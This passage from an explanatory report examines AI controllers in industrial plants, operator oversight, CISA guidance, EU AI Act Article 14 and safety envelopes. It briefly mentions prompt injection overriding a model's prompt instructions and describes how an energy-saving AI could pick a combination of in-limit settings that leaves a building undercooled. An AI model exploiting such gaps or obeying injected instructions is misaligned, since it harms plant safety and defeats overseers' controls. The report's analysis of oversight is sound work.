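A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials, has used learned control for longer. An AI from the automation company Yokogawa controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level while the column uses as much waste heat as possible, to reduce the steam it needs. Rain or snow can quickly upset this balance. Before the AI, conventional automatic control had failed to maintain it, and operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

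According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, the companies first trained the AI on a simulator. For the next six months it only proposed valve settings, and operators entered the ones they accepted. At 96 adjustments a day, it would have made about 17,500 proposals in that time.

Entering the AI's numbers added little work for the Yokkaichi operators, who already moved the valves by hand. Confirmation added more work at Google, where the system otherwise ran itself. The review also gave the company evidence about p, the chance that a proposed action is wrong, before it removed the human check. This evidence is good for ordinary days but poor for rare events, which may not occur in six months. The published accounts do not include the number of proposals the operators rejected, which would have been the most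 useful result of this stage.

The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Fixed rules limited what it could do. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed active, as did the separate emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. Operators could stop the AI and return to conventional control. Yokogawa (2022) reports that all the product met its quality standards, and ENEOS says that nobody had to take over during that time.

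In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators could already override the AI, but they had no good way to tell an unfamiliar correct action from a wrong one. If they had stopped it each time it surprised them, they would probably have interrupted many useful actions.

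The AI stayed in use after the trial. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over about a year it coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS says that by 2026 it had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model. This evidence comes from Yokogawa, which sells the system, and ENEOS, a satisfied customer.

The record may also cover more than one model. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. It later described a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, also after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true, but engineers were still improving the model, so the record does not show that an AI left alone would have adapted equally well.

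In October, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger application at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated AI controllers run the process that removes acidic gases from natural gas. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

The table compares the reported savings.

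| Site | Who changed the settings | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Operators | Periods without the AI | 40% of cooling energy |
| Google, 2018 | AI | Past performance | 12%, rising to about 30%, of cooling energy |
| University campus | AI | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% of cooling-plant energy |
| Commercial complex | AI | Tuned rules on alternate days | 13% of cooling-plant energy |
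| Yokkaichi | AI | Manual control | 40% of steam |
| Fadhili | AI | Earlier operation, apparently | 10–15% of steam and amine (the gas-absorbing chemical), about 5% of power |

The most careful comparison found savings of 9% at the campus and 13% at the commercial complex. The sites differ too much for this to show that the other figures are inflated, but a company with good existing controls that is planning such a system should probably expect savings closer to 10% than 40%.

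### Language models and industrial equipment

These specialised controllers can produce only a few numbers, such as a valve position or a water temperature. A language model connected to a plant could read a maintenance log, interpret an operator's request and call any function the plant's engineers had made available. This makes it more flexible, but also makes its mistakes harder to list in advance.

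According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), companies typically run predictive models close to the machinery and language models in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The guide warns that language models can produce plausible but false information, and concludes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. It also mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes.

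Measurements of how well people check an AI agent's requests come from studies of software tasks. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, volunteers who checked an agent's office work took a median of 33 seconds per proposal with the best display and still approved almost a quarter of the bad ones. At that speed, checking a proposal every five minutes around the clock would take more than two and a half hours a day.

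Plant operators might be better or worse than the volunteers at spotting faulty proposals. An experienced operator knows the plant far better than the volunteers knew their invented office. But the volunteers could check each proposal against the user's written instructions, while an operator looking at 12 new cooling settings has no such text. Each setting may look normal even if the combination is faulty. Physical actions can also be harder to reverse than a purchase order.

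A fixed limit on a valve works the same way whether the command comes from a language model, a specialised controller or an attacker who has deceived one of them. This is a good reason to put limits in the plant's own control system, where the model cannot change them. Instructions in the model's prompt are much weaker, because a model can misread them or an attacker can override them.

### What the security agencies recommend

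CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote its guide with the NSA, the FBI, Australia's cyber security centre and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guide, published on 3 December 2025, is voluntary and covers operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

The guide recommends limiting AI's active control of such equipment "without a human in the loop", but it does not call for a person to confirm every action. For systems that only advise, it suggests reviewing recommendations through the company's normal process for approving changes. For AI that actively changes control logic, it recommends having a person step in at points based on safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or a change in the plant's state. It warns that when AI has direct control, a problem can grow before operators notice it.

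Companies should also define when the AI is too unreliable to stay in control and ordinary automation or manual operation should take over. They should log its inputs and outputs and watch for drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Staff should learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor.

The guide cites both safety and delays in the AI's response as reasons to keep a person in the loop. A person may well improve safety, but the second reason is weak, because adding a person to a system that is already too slow makes it slower. The delay is a better reason to leave the fastest actions to ordinary automatic equipment.

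Falling back on manual operation also requires people who can still do the work, and the guide warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode their skills. At Yokkaichi, operators would have to adjust the two valves by hand every 15 minutes, as they did before, and an operator hired after 2022 may never have done that for long. Washington Metro had a similar problem with an operator who rarely opened train doors by hand. Operators at a plant with a manual fallback therefore need to practice using it regularly.

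### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will legally require human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text of Article 14, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, designers must enable people to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it works.

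As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system in a safe state. This amounts to requiring an override. The article requires confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two competent people normally have to verify a match before anyone acts on it.

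Stopping "in a safe state" means something different for each plant. If an AI controls a data centre's cooling, switching off the pumps would be dangerous, so the stop button has to end the AI's control while the cooling continues. Google's system does this by returning to ordinary rules.

The article also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the act deals inadequately with design and context as causes of that tendency because it concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems. The evidence from pilots supports this criticism, since pilots who had little trust in their automation still missed its errors.

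Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses on the act's own list, which includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. Machinery will get separate requirements under its own law. A system on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly.

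Many industrial controllers may fall outside the article. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that an AI system is not high-risk merely because it is used in a listed sector. Its classification depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended law, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant only to improve performance or automate a task has no such function.

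An AI that only saves energy seems to fall outside that part of the definition. But the definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property, and a cooling controller's failure could do so if nothing else limited the controller. Its provider could argue that separate protection makes a failure harmless. If regulators accept this argument, a plant with good independent limits would have fewer legal duties to oversee its AI.

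### Fixed limits around a changing controller

Google, Luo's team and ENEOS all gave the AI a safety envelope, a set of limits within which it can act without human confirmation. The case for this is strong when the AI acts often, because people can discuss the limits for weeks before the system starts, and equipment can then check every action instantly. A limit such as "never below 5°C" is also much easier to test than a neural network.

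The envelope reduces W, the cost of a wrong action in the earlier inequality. Suppose that one setting in 20 is wrong, that an operator would catch half of these, and that a wrong setting inside the envelope wastes $20 of electricity. Asking the operator to confirm each setting then prevents an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $20, or $0.50, of waste. Two minutes of the operator's time at $60 an hour costs $2, so acting at once is cheaper. If there were no envelope and one setting in 1,000 would cause $100,000 of damage, asking would prevent another $50 of harm per setting on average, far more than the $2 it costs. An envelope that blocked all those damaging settings would prevent an average of $100 of harm per setting, with almost no delay.

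The objection to an envelope is that someone wrote it in advance, so it has the same weakness as the heating rule that assumes closed windows. Luo and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Their AI had to obey 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting readings. The building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list every unacceptable one beforehand. Some limits conflicted and left the AI with no permitted action. In other cases, the limits barred the AI from sensible actions that the ordinary controller took.

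Those faults made the envelope too tight, which costs energy but is fairly safe. Gaps are more dangerous and harder to find. Suppose an AI may supply chilled water at 5 to 10°C and pump it at 50 to 100 litres a second, and the water comes back from the building at 15°C. Each litre absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules per degree, so the cooling power is

4.2 × flow × (15 − supply temperature) kilowatts

A building that needs 2,000 kilowatts of cooling can get 2,100 from water at 10°C with a flow of 100, or from water at 5°C with a flow of 50. Water at 10°C with a flow of 50 provides only 1,050 kilowatts, even though both settings are within their limits. An AI designed to save energy is especially likely to choose this combination, because warmer water and slower pumps each use less electricity. The designer can add a limit that rules out the combination, but only after noticing the problem.

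Limits on single actions can also fail to limit the combined effect of repeated actions. The original MCAS, for example, limited each movement of the stabiliser but not the total movement.

The envelope also depends on accurate measurements. Luo and colleagues found sensors that had drifted, stuck or jumped, and some whose readings were in different units from the limits they were checked against. Limits on predicted readings also depend on the AI's own model, which makes the predictions, so only the limits on settings are certain to hold.

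People may also loosen the limits over time. Gamble and Gao expected to widen Google's limits as the technology matured, and Luo's team relaxed some of theirs after working through them with Trane. Relaxing a limit was reasonable where it had been wrong, but a long run without trouble within narrow limits is weak evidence of what the AI will do within wider ones. When Boeing gave its MCAS flight-control software more authority at low speeds, it kept the hazard rating it had assigned before the change.

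Confirming every action would not solve most of these problems. An operator who relies on the same drifting sensor as the AI will often approve the same wrong setting, and one who must confirm settings 288 times a day may overlook a bad combination of normal-looking numbers. Independent protection helps more, particularly if it has its own sensors and responds to the result, such as a hot server room, regardless of which settings caused it. In a process that changes slowly, this protection may give operators enough time to investigate before anything breaks.

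People are more useful for correcting the envelope. Luo's team regularly compared the AI's choices with those of the ordinary controller and found several limits that were too strict by investigating the differences. They could do this over days, with Trane's engineers and the building managers present, without delaying a decision due in five minutes. Such comparisons find excessive limits more easily than missing ones, because the ordinary controller seldom tries the unusual combinations that would reveal a missing limit.
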